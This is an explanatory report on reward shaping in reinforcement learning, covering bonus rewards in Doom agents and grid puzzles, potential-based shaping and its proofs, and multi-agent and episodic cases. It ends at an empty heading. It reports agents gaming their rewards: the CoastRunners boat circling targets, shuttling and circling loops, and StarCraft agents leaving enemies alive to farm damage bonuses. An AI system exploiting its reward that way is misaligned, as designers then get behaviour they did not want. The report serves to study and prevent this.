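# How bonus rewards added to a game score change what reinforcement-learning agents learn

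## What is a bonus reward, and why do designers add one to a game score?

A bonus reward is an amount that a designer adds to a game's score while training a program to play the game. The program, called an agent, learns by trial and error, but game points often come too rarely for it to learn much from them. Designers therefore also reward smaller things along the way, such as picking up ammunition, turning toward an opponent or entering an unfamiliar room. Researchers call this reward shaping. Its drawback is that the agent learns to seek a high total of points and bonuses, while the designer cares only about the points.

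### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where an agent learns from rewards instead of from examples of correct behaviour. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The game then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. In a shooting game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the actions might be moving, turning and firing, and the reward might be 1 for a kill and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training changes the policy to earn more reward.

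"More" here means more in the long run. The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each one shrunk according to how far off it lies:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

In this formula, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) sets γ to 0.99 for an agent that plays the shooter Doom. At that setting, a point 10 steps away counts for about 0.90 and a point 200 steps away for about 0.13. Because games involve chance, the same policy earns different returns from one play to the next. The value of a policy π, written J(π) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), is its average return.

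### Why the score alone teaches slowly

Lample and Chaplot trained an agent to play Doom deathmatches, in which players hunt one another through a map. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and its score was the number of opponents it killed minus the number of times it killed itself. To earn its first point, it had to wander until it met an enemy, aim at it, and hit it with a slow-moving rocket. In another version of the task, used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016), an enemy took several shots to kill, and the agent received its +1 only for the kill.

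An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Suppose that random play meets an enemy in one attempt out of 10, lines it up in one of every 20 meetings, and then hits it one time in 10. One attempt in 2,000 then earns a point. A reward this rare is called a sparse reward. The other 1,999 attempts all earn nothing, whether the agent's rocket just misses or the agent spends five minutes facing a wall. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when every failure has the same total, the agent has no information to guide its search.

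After the first kill, the agent must also work out which of its many earlier actions deserve credit. Lample and Chaplot's agent estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. After each step, it moves that estimate toward the reward plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state. If the reward is zero, the update relies entirely on another estimate. A kill corrects the estimate for the final shot, which later corrects the estimate for the step before it, and so on back toward the moment when the agent turned down the right corridor. The agent also learns from random samples of its million most recent frames, hardly any of which carry a reward.

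### Adding bonuses to the score

Lample and Chaplot addressed this by rewarding more things. The part of their agent that handled fighting received small rewards for picking up health, weapons and ammunition, and small penalties for taking damage or firing. A separate part that steered the agent around the map also received a small reward for distance travelled. Rewards for Doom agents typically combine positive and negative terms, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

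In general form, the reward the agent trains on is

shaped reward = score + w₁·b₁ + w₂·b₂ + …

Each b measures something the designer wants to encourage, and each weight w sets how much it counts. A penalty is a bonus with a negative weight. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total reward as R + F, where R is the score and F is everything added to it, and notes that the agent trains on R + F although the designer judges it on R alone. Bahrpeyma uses "shaping" only when the designer adds to the score and leaves the score itself in place. The guarantees proved for shaping do not automatically apply when the designer replaces the score with another reward.

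The sum can have many terms. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024), which built a neural network to simulate Doom, gave its Doom-playing agent 1,000 points for killing an enemy, 300 for hitting one, 100 for an item and 500 for finding a secret. Entering a new area earned at least 20 points, and more with distance. The agent lost 100 points when something hit it and 5,000 when it died, and each point of health gained or lost was worth 10. If it hits an enemy three times, kills it, picks up an item, takes two hits and ends 20 health points down, its shaped reward is 900 + 1,000 + 100 − 200 − 200 = 1,600. If kills are the score, 1,000 of that is score and the remaining 600 is bonus.

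The weights matter as much as the choice of what to pay for. In an early version of their agent, Lample and Chaplot tried a penalty for using ammunition, because the agent fired constantly in the hope that an enemy would cross its line of fire. With a small penalty it kept firing, and with a large one it never fired at all. (They concluded that the agent could not reliably see enemies, which no penalty would fix.)

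Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give a cleaner example from DoorKey-5×5, a small grid puzzle where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents with no bonus solved it in 99.8% of their final attempts. With a bonus for unfamiliar situations, the success rate was 100% at a weight of 0.01, about 15% at 0.1 and under 5% at 0.5.

### Kinds of bonus

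Bonuses differ in what they reward. Some reward movement, either for its own sake or toward a goal. Others reward orientation, meaning which way the agent faces. Novelty bonuses reward reaching situations the agent has rarely or never seen. Researchers often classify these as "intrinsic motivation", which *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) lists separately from shaping as a remedy for sparse rewards. This report includes them because they are also added to the score during training. The remaining bonuses reward intermediate events that usually happen on the way to scoring a point, such as hitting an enemy or picking up a weapon.

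They also differ in how they pay. A per-step bonus arrives at every moment a condition holds, and an event bonus arrives once each time something happens. Most of what designers want to encourage could be paid for either way:

| What the bonus pays for | Paid per step | Paid per event |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and heading | Distance covered since the last step | Reaching a checkpoint |
| Orientation | Every moment the ball is straight ahead | Turning to face an enemy that has just appeared |
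| Novelty | How unfamiliar the current screen is | Entering a new part of the map |
| Intermediate events | Every moment spent carrying the key | Picking up the key |

How often a bonus is given matters because small bonuses add up. In a larger version of the key-and-door puzzle, DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues had a language model write the bonuses, and one of its reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps earn 1 point, as much as a typical sparse reward for reaching a goal, and the agent walked in circles. Collecting a repeatable reward over and over without getting closer to the intended outcome is called farming. Agents can also farm a bonus for an event if the event can recur, for instance when an item reappears after the agent has taken it. Giving the bonus only for the first occurrence in each attempt prevents this, though Wang and colleagues point out that even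 a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers. Only bonuses of particular mathematical forms, the best known being potential-based shaping, are proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Three outcomes, and the score cost

An agent trained with a bonus normally gets better at earning it, but its game score may rise, fall or stay the same.

As an agent earns more bonus, its score may rise, stall or fall. The designer hopes both will rise, as they did on DoorKey-8×8, where agents with hand-written bonuses eventually solved the puzzle every time. The agent that walked in circles on the same puzzle collected a high reward, but its score stalled and it succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. The score falls when the agent gives up points to earn more bonus. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour of this sort in the strategy game StarCraft II, where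 agents rewarded for damage stopped finishing off enemies whose shields grew back.

Watching the score over a single training run does not settle whether the bonus helped, since the score might have risen faster without it. That takes a second agent, trained for the same time on the score alone. The difference between them is the score cost:

score cost = J_score(agent trained without the bonus) − J_score(agent trained with it)

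J_score counts only the game score, whatever the agent trained on. The difference is positive when the bonus lowered the score and negative when the bonus raised it. This comparison is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. In practice, researchers usually compare plain points, wins or success rates instead of discounted returns.

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on a range of grid puzzles, ten times each, for 3,000 attempts per run. The success rates below are for the last 100 attempts.

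| Puzzle | Score only | With hand-written bonuses | Score cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3% | 100.0% | −97.7 |
| KeyCorridor (search a corridor) | 11.7% | 29.2% | −17.5 |
| LavaGap (get past lava) | 64.4% | 63.1% | 1.3 |
| FourRooms (find a goal across rooms) | 27.2% | 17.7% | 9.5 |

The LavaGap figure is indistinguishable from zero, because results there varied by 15 points or more from run to run. The FourRooms loss is larger than the variation between runs and looks real. The agents may have collected bonuses instead of looking for the goal, or badly chosen bonuses may have just slowed their learning. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

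The circling agent's 5% was no worse than the 2.3% that agents managed on that puzzle without a bonus, so the bonus caused little or no loss in score. Yet other agents reached 100% with better bonuses. Comparing agents with and without a bonus measures how much score the designer lost by adding it, but not how much a better one would have gained. The result also depends on when the agents are compared. A bonus that saves time early may look excellent after an hour of training and pointless after a week, once the agent without it has caught up.

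Designers can't see any of this in the total reward, the number they most often watch during training, because it is the sum of the score and the bonus. The same rise of 40 on the total reward curve could mean that the score rose by 10 and the bonus by 30, that the score stayed the same and the bonus rose by 40, or that the score fell by 10 and the bonus rose by 50.

Logging the score separately helps, but looking at both numbers at a single point in training can still mislead. Wang and colleagues used an automatic rule that raised a warning when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. They describe it as a rule of thumb, not proof of a problem. When they switched it off in a small test on KeyCorridor, with three runs per condition, average success rose from 71% to 100%. They think the rule had been raising false alarms and prompting unnecessary changes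 to bonuses. Three runs are few, and results on that puzzle varied widely, but the explanation is plausible because an agent that has learned the early steps but not yet the last one also shows a high bonus and a low score.

### A flawed bonus or a flawed score?

The game score can itself be a poor proxy, meaning something measurable that earns reward in place of the outcome the designer wants. The best-known stories about misguided game agents often confuse this fault with a badly chosen bonus. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to a shaping reward. The original account, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), describes no added bonus. The game itself gave points for hitting targets and none for progress round the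 course, and the researchers used its score unchanged.

NetHack, a dungeon game, is a similar case. Winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back to the surface, which happens so rarely that researchers commonly train agents on the game's points instead. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. The points had replaced the real goal, whereas the StarCraft II researchers had added a bonus for damage to guide learning.

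CoastRunners shows that an agent will exploit a badly chosen reward, but it doesn't show that adding a bonus to a sound score does harm, since nobody added one. The two faults are also detected differently. A designer who suspects a bonus can train a second agent without it and compare scores. That test would not have exposed the problem in CoastRunners, because the boat was scoring very well; someone had to notice that it never finished the race.

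## When does a bonus change which strategy pays best?

A bonus changes which strategy pays best when some other strategy gains more in bonus than it gives up in score. Suppose policy A has the highest score. If J_bonus counts only the bonus, as J_score counts only the score, policy B overtakes A in shaped reward exactly when

J_bonus(B) − J_bonus(A) > J_score(A) − J_score(B)

A designer can rarely check this condition, since it covers every policy, including ones nobody has thought of. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of bonus that removes the need to check, because it adds up to the same total for every policy. The left side of the inequality is then always zero, so no policy can overtake the best one.

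### Stopping one step short

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with a goal at the end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one complete play of the game). The discount factor is 0.95. To help the agent reach the goal, the designer adds a bonus of c for every step toward it, but no penalty for stepping away.

An agent one step from the goal can finish at once, for 10 + c. It can also step back, step forward, and go on like that forever. The backward steps earn nothing and the forward steps earn c each, so shuttling pays

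0.95c + 0.95³c + 0.95⁵c + … = 0.95c / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.74c

At c = 1, finishing is the better strategy, with a return of 11 against 9.74 for shuttling. At c = 2, shuttling is better, with 19.5 against 12 for finishing. The switch happens where 10 + c = 9.74c, near c = 1.14. At c = 2, an agent that starts further down the corridor seems to behave sensibly for most of the way. It walks toward the goal because every step is rewarded, but then it moves back and forth between the last two squares and scores zero.

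The discount factor matters as much as the size of the bonus. At 0.99, the value that Lample and Chaplot used for Doom, the switch comes at c = 0.21, about 2% of what the goal is worth. At 0.999 it comes at 0.02. Shuttling gains the most from a high γ because nearly all its payments lie far in the future. (Below a γ of about 0.62, no value of c would make shuttling worthwhile.)

### Reward loops

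Shuttling is a small example of a reward loop, a series of moves that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in bonus. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a version without discounting. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward and a step back therefore add 2 − 1 = 1. By repeating them, an agent with unlimited time can collect more than 100 without ever reaching the goal, much like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles in an experiment described in the next section.

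A loop need not involve movement. If the agent gets a bonus for each step it spends facing the ball, standing still and facing the ball is a one-step loop. Wang and colleagues point out that such bonuses can encourage the agent to prolong the episode, because the bonuses stop when the episode ends.

A one-time bonus can't create a loop, but it can make a detour the better strategy. For example, an item might lie three steps behind the agent in the corridor, with a single bonus of b for picking it up and no bonus for direction. Finishing at once earns 10. Fetching the item first and then finishing earns 0.95²b + 0.95⁶ × 10, or about 0.90b + 7.35, which is more than 10 once b exceeds about 2.9. The agent then reaches the goal six steps late, which lowers its discounted score by roughly a quarter. Raising b further doesn't lower the score any more in this example, whereas an agent caught in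 a loop never scores.

### The potential-based theorem

The obvious repair for the corridor is to charge for steps away from the goal. Potential-based shaping does this in a precise way. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, usually as a rough guess at how promising that state is. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the score does not change which policies are best, however inaccurate the potential is.

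The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Over T steps, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write it out, the return with the bonus is

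G′ = G + γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return from the score alone. If play goes on indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some bound, then the middle term shrinks to nothing. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent has no influence over the state it starts in. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

In the corridor, let Φ = −c × distance to the goal. Finishing from one step away earns a bonus of 0.95 × 0 + c = c. Stepping back instead earns 0.95 × (−2c) + c = −0.9c, and stepping forward again earns 0.95 × (−c) + 2c = 1.05c. If the agent repeats these two steps forever, its discounted bonuses add up to exactly c, the same as the bonus for finishing.

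| c | Finish, either bonus | Shuttle, plain bonus | Shuttle, potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 9.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 19.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 48.7 | 5 |

With the potential-based bonus, finishing is always worth 10 more than shuttling, just as it is with no bonus at all.

One trip back and forth still earns a small net bonus, −0.9c + 0.95 × 1.05c = 0.0975c. But however many trips the agent makes, its total discounted bonus never exceeds c, the amount the finishing agent receives at once.

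The guarantee depends on the γ in the formula, which is easy to leave out. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as an example of a bonus that is not safe in general when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.95, an agent can move to a state whose potential is higher by c and return one step later, when the loss counts for only 95% as much. Each round trip then adds 0.05c to the agent's total, and nothing offsets this gain when the formula omits γ.

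Klassen's slides follow the original proof, which works with the value of each action instead of whole episodes. Let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Adding the bonus changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. This identity holds for any policy, so a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best possible score also falls 0.5 short of the best possible shaped reward. This matters in practice because trained agents are seldom optimal. With the plain bonus at c = 2, by contrast, the policy with the highest shaped reward has a game score of zero.

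The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit a similar result to Porteus in 1975, long before researchers applied it to training agents.

### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have the potential-based form, there is some game in which adding it makes a worse policy score highest. Such a bonus does not necessarily do harm in every game. For example, the plain corridor bonus at c = 1 lacks the potential-based form, but finishing is still the best policy.

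The proof constructs a game in which the bonus changes the best strategy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) uses the same construction, which needs only three states. From the first state, the agent can go straight to the last one or take a detour through the middle one. Suppose the bonus, after discounting, is 2 higher for the detour, and the score is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route then has the better score, but the detour's shaped reward (score plus bonus) is higher by 1. In general, if the bonus is higher by Δ on one route, a score that is higher by Δ/2 on the other is enough for the bonus to reverse the ranking. To leave the best strategy unchanged in every game, a bonus must add up to the same total along all routes from a given start, and Jenner and colleagues show that only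 potential-based bonuses do.

The original converse assumed that the designer knew nothing about how the game works, so its proof could use games in which a player jumps from any state to any other. Real designers know more. In a maze game, for instance, they know that the player moves one square at a time, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only safe form given such partial knowledge, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

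More bonuses are safe when the designer knows the game completely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set for a single known game. A new reward R′ keeps the same best policies if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that, for every action a,

average of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

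with equality exactly when a is one of the best actions under the original score. Put simply, the best actions must remain the best everywhere, and no others may join them. The corridor bonus passes this test at c = 1 and fails it at c = 2. Applying the test requires knowing the best action in every state, and a designer who knew that would have little reason to train an agent. Potential-based shaping is valuable because it needs no such knowledge.

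### When the episode ends

The proof dropped the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) by assuming that play never stops. When a game ends, as most do, the potential of the final state remains in the total. The agent's choices determine that final state, so the remaining term can change which policy is best.

In an example from Grześ, one ending is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, while a second is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. An agent entering from a neighbouring state with zero potential receives 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second, so the second gives more reward for any γ above about 0.1.

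The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same state may therefore have zero potential in an episode that ends there and its usual potential in one that passes through it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the same rule for finite episodes.

The rule can make the reward for reaching the goal negative. Suppose the corridor's designer measures closeness instead of distance, with Φ = c × (10 − distance) and c = 2. The potential is 18 one step from the goal and must be 0 at the goal, so the winning step earns a bonus of −18 and a net reward of −8. Shuttling back and forth forever from that same position earns a total of −18, so finishing is still better by 10.

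This protection is lost if the designer forgets the time limit and the potential still counts when time runs out. Suppose the episode stops after 10 steps. An agent that moves back and forth and ends on the square beside the goal keeps 0.95¹⁰ × 18 = 10.8 from the potential. Its total is −7.2, which is higher than the −8 for winning.

For games without discounting, Klassen's account also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that yields no further reward and has zero potential.

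### Potentials as starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what a potential-based bonus does during learning for agents that learn like Lample and Chaplot's but store their estimates for each action in a table instead of a neural network.

Suppose one such agent receives the bonus, while another receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's update, and the second agent's higher starting estimates for s′ and s add the same quantity to its own. The second agent's estimates therefore stay Φ(s) higher than the first's for every action in s. Any rule that picks actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all common rules do,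 gives both agents the same behaviour.

A fixed potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable, which the agent gradually replaces with what it learns from experience. The plain corridor bonus, by contrast, adds reward for as long as the agent keeps moving back and forth.

The equivalence breaks down if the potential changes during training, but the guarantee survives. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on time as well as on the state:

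F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The sum still telescopes as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one added when it entered. Recalculating the old state's potential with the latest version of Φ would stop the terms from cancelling.

One experiment tested this with deliberately useless potentials. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with −1 for each step and +100 at the exit. In one condition, every state the agent entered received a random potential between 0 and 50. In the other, the potential was random between 0 and the distance to the exit, which tended to push the agent away from the exit. The potentials kept changing in both conditions. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents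 with no bonus.

This extension lets designers learn or adjust a potential while the agent trains, as the 2026 work with vision language models does. It also matters for novelty bonuses, which fade as the agent explores. A later section covers the potential-based forms of these bonuses.

When the potential depends on the agent's action, the amount left over at the start is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which varies with the first action and so no longer cancels when the agent compares its options. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the guarantee then holds only after the potential's effect is removed from the learned values. It also recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for turning any bonus into a potential-based one that depends on actions and time, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

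### Games with several players

In a game with several learning players, each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead of a single best policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each player has a different potential, as long as the potentials are zero in final states. They also proved that, as with a single player, any other kind of bonus changes the equilibria in some games.

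But a game can have many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will learn. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) tested this on a small coordination game. The first player chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, both players earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is matching on the risky one. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first player would do better switching to the safe route.

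| Bonus | What the players learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, in 72% of cases |
| Potential-based, favouring a match | To match, in 100% of cases |
| Potential-based, favouring a mismatch | To take the safe route; they never learned to match |
| Not potential-based, with 30 for a mismatch | To mismatch |

The misleading potential made the players worse off, but they still ended up at one of the game's original equilibria. They learned to fail on purpose only with the bonus that was not potential-based. Failing was then the rational choice because the bonus of 30 exceeded the loss of 10.

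Grześ used the same game to show why final states matter here too. If the game ends when the players reach an outcome, and the mismatch outcome keeps a large enough potential, failing to match becomes a new equilibrium.

### Why the learned policy can still differ

The theorem is about which policy is best, but training doesn't always find that policy. Learning with a table of estimates converges on it only under ideal conditions, which include trying every action in every state infinitely often. Real training stops long before that. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls invariance "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement", meaning that it determines where learning would end up but not how quickly it gets there. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering the agent away from the parts of the game where it could score.

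The two corridor potentials show how this happens. At c = 2, both −2 × distance and 2 × (10 − distance) rise by 2 with every step toward the goal. They differ only by a constant of 20, except at the goal itself, where both are zero. Take an agent that stands next to the goal and whose estimates all start at 0, and let it try each action once:

| Potential | Finishing | Stepping back |
|---|---|---|
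| −2 × distance | 12 | −1.8 |
| 2 × (10 − distance) | −8 | −2.8 |

With the distance potential, the agent prefers to finish from its first success. With the closeness potential, finishing looks like the worst move early in training. The estimate for stepping back falls to its true value of about −9, below the −8 for finishing, only after the agent has learned how low the returns from the neighbouring square are. The best policy is the same in both cases, but an agent that stops training early may learn it with the distance potential and not with the closeness potential.

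Under Wiewiora's equivalence, using the closeness potential is like starting with an estimate of 18 for a square whose true value is 10, so the agent has to unlearn the overestimate. Starting too low can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which agents that started with estimates below the true values could need time exponential in the size of the game to reach the goal even once. In games without randomness, starting estimates above the true values avoided this.

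Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of each state's true value under the best policy as the potential. For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes as intended 80% of the time, Klassen's slides give the example of minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the potential equals the true value exactly, the best action in every state earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent has to look one step ahead to find the best action, but no further.

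Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on the best route after 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, every action the agent tries looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it has to work through all of them. A mediocre action can look better than everything untried when estimates start at −1, and the agent may stick with it.

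Potential-based bonuses can also have the wrong sign for small steps. With a positive potential, a step toward the goal earns a positive bonus only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s). At γ = 0.95 and a potential of 18, this threshold is about 0.95. Each step in the corridor raises the potential by 2, so its bonus is positive. If the agent moved a quarter of a square at a time, each step would raise the potential by only 0.5 and earn a bonus of about −0.43, penalizing the agent for moving toward the goal. Negative potentials can instead reward small steps backward. This is a practical concern because games that run at many frames per second are full of small steps.

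Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-final state, chosen to suit the agent's starting estimates and the ordinary score per step. This does not change the best policy, but it changes which early steps appear rewarding to the agent. They warn that it can also add a large bonus to every ending, which draws the agent toward any ending it finds, or a large penalty, which keeps it away from all of them, including the goal.

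A potential-based bonus can therefore still lower the score an agent has reached when training stops. But if the agent's learning method converges on the best policy, enough further training removes this effect. With the plain corridor bonus at c = 2, further training only makes the agent more reliable at stopping one step short.

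## What do agents learn when they are paid for moving or for heading toward a goal?

Agents given a bonus for moving usually learn to move. Whether their score improves depends largely on whether they can repeat the movement without making progress, as in the shuttling example, and on whether the route to the goal ever leads away from it. When the route does lead away, a bonus for getting closer to the goal discourages the right move.

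### The bicycle that rode in circles

The clearest early case involves a simulated bicycle rather than a game. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

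Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gains on a distant goal and loses none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gains 40 metres during half of each lap and loses them during the other half, so it earns 40 points per 126-metre lap. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it earns 100 points per 314-metre lap, which is the same rate of 1/π, or about 0.32 points per metre ridden. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 point per metre, but only for 1,000 metres. Without discounting, circling earns more in total after about 3.1 kilometres.

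Leaving aside any reward for arriving, circling earns more discounted reward than riding straight to the goal only if a reward a kilometre away keeps more than 68% of its value. A kilometre takes thousands of simulated steps, so at a discount factor such as 0.99, riding straight would earn more. The circling may therefore have been a habit that the bonus failed to correct, rather than the strategy that earned the most reward. An agent that can't yet steer well will circle anyway, and this one collected a bonus on half of every lap.

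Learning to ride a bicycle straight is hard in itself. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook mentions a reinforcement-learning approach that still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. Cook's own two-neuron network could ride in a chosen direction.

Under either explanation, the fix is to subtract reward when the agent rides away from the goal. In Klassen's simplified version, where a step forward and a step back together gain 1, subtracting 3 for each step in the wrong direction turns that gain into a loss of 2. For the bicycle, the losses on one half of the lap would cancel the gains on the other half.

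### Penalties for facing the wrong way

A bonus for heading can also lean much more on penalties than on rewards. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used one for simulated cars that learn by driving among copies of themselves. A car earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. At every step it also receives

C × [min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025 × (1 − |α| / 90°)]

where α is the angle between the car and the road, and C is a weight drawn at random, never above 0.025. Facing straight along the road earns 0.0025C. Facing sideways earns nothing. Facing backwards loses 1.0025C, about 400 times as much as facing forwards earns.

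At the highest weight, a car would need 4,000 steps of perfect alignment to earn as much as it gets from one waypoint, and ten steps facing backwards would lose that amount. A car that drove in circles, spending equal time at every angle, would lose about 0.32C per step on average, whereas the bicycle gained from circling. A parked car facing the right way still collects the bonus indefinitely, but the bonus is so small that almost any reachable waypoint is worth more.

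A reward that combines movement and heading can teach an agent to move in the right direction while facing the wrong way. Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem*, a guide to training simulated robots, multiplies a small wheeled robot's forward speed by how well it is aligned with a commanded direction. The robots trained faster with this reward than with the guide's previous one, but they learned to drive in reverse when the command pointed behind them. Reversing makes the forward speed negative, and facing away from the command makes the alignment negative, so the product is positive.

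The guide notes that this may be acceptable. Speed multiplied by alignment is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, whichever way it faces, and the robots maximised that. A bonus for speed toward the ball in the car-football game Rocket League, discussed in the next section, also ignores which way the car faces. A designer who also wants the agent to face forwards has to reward that separately.

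### Distance travelled in Doom

Lample and Chaplot rewarded their Doom agent for the distance it moved in any direction. The agent consists of two neural networks. The action network fights when an enemy is visible, and the navigation network takes over when there is no visible enemy or the agent has run out of ammunition. Only the navigation network received the distance bonus. It trained on a map without enemies, where it could move forward, turn left or turn right. It also received rewards for picking up items and penalties for walking on lava.

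Lample and Chaplot report that the distance bonus helped the agent explore faster and kept it from turning in circles, since turning on the spot covers no distance. But running laps around a room would earn as much as running down a new corridor. The reward for items gave the agent a reason to go elsewhere. Aimless running could also do only limited damage, because a separate action network took over once an enemy appeared, and that network had never been trained on the distance bonus.

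They compare agents with and without the whole navigation network, over 15 minutes of play on each map, but do not compare agents with and without the bonus. The last column below gives the score, which is kills minus suicides.

| Maps | Navigation network | Items | Kills | Suicides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small, familiar map | Without | 14 | 167 | 15 | 152 |
| | With | 46 | 138 | 10 | 128 |
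| Ten training maps (average) | Without | 52.9 | 43.0 | 1.7 | 41.3 |
| | With | 92.2 | 66.8 | 3.1 | 63.7 |
| Three new maps (average) | Without | 62.3 | 32.0 | 0.3 | 31.7 |
| | With | 94.7 | 43.0 | 1.3 | 41.7 |

The agent collected more items in all three settings, but its score rose only on the larger sets of maps and fell by 24 points on the small map. Lample and Chaplot emphasise the ratio of kills to deaths, which improved in every setting because the agent died less often. They point out that the small map was full of opponents, so the agent didn't need to look for them. On the other maps it started with only a pistol and had more to gain from finding better weapons. The drop on the small map was measured in a single 15-minute test, so part of it may be chance.

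These results show that a network trained to move around and collect things helps when there is something worth finding. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the distance bonus, because the comparison agent also lacked the item rewards and the second network. Having two networks also mattered. When Lample and Chaplot trained a single network for the whole game, the agent tended to stay in one area and wait for enemies.

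### Teaching movement before the match

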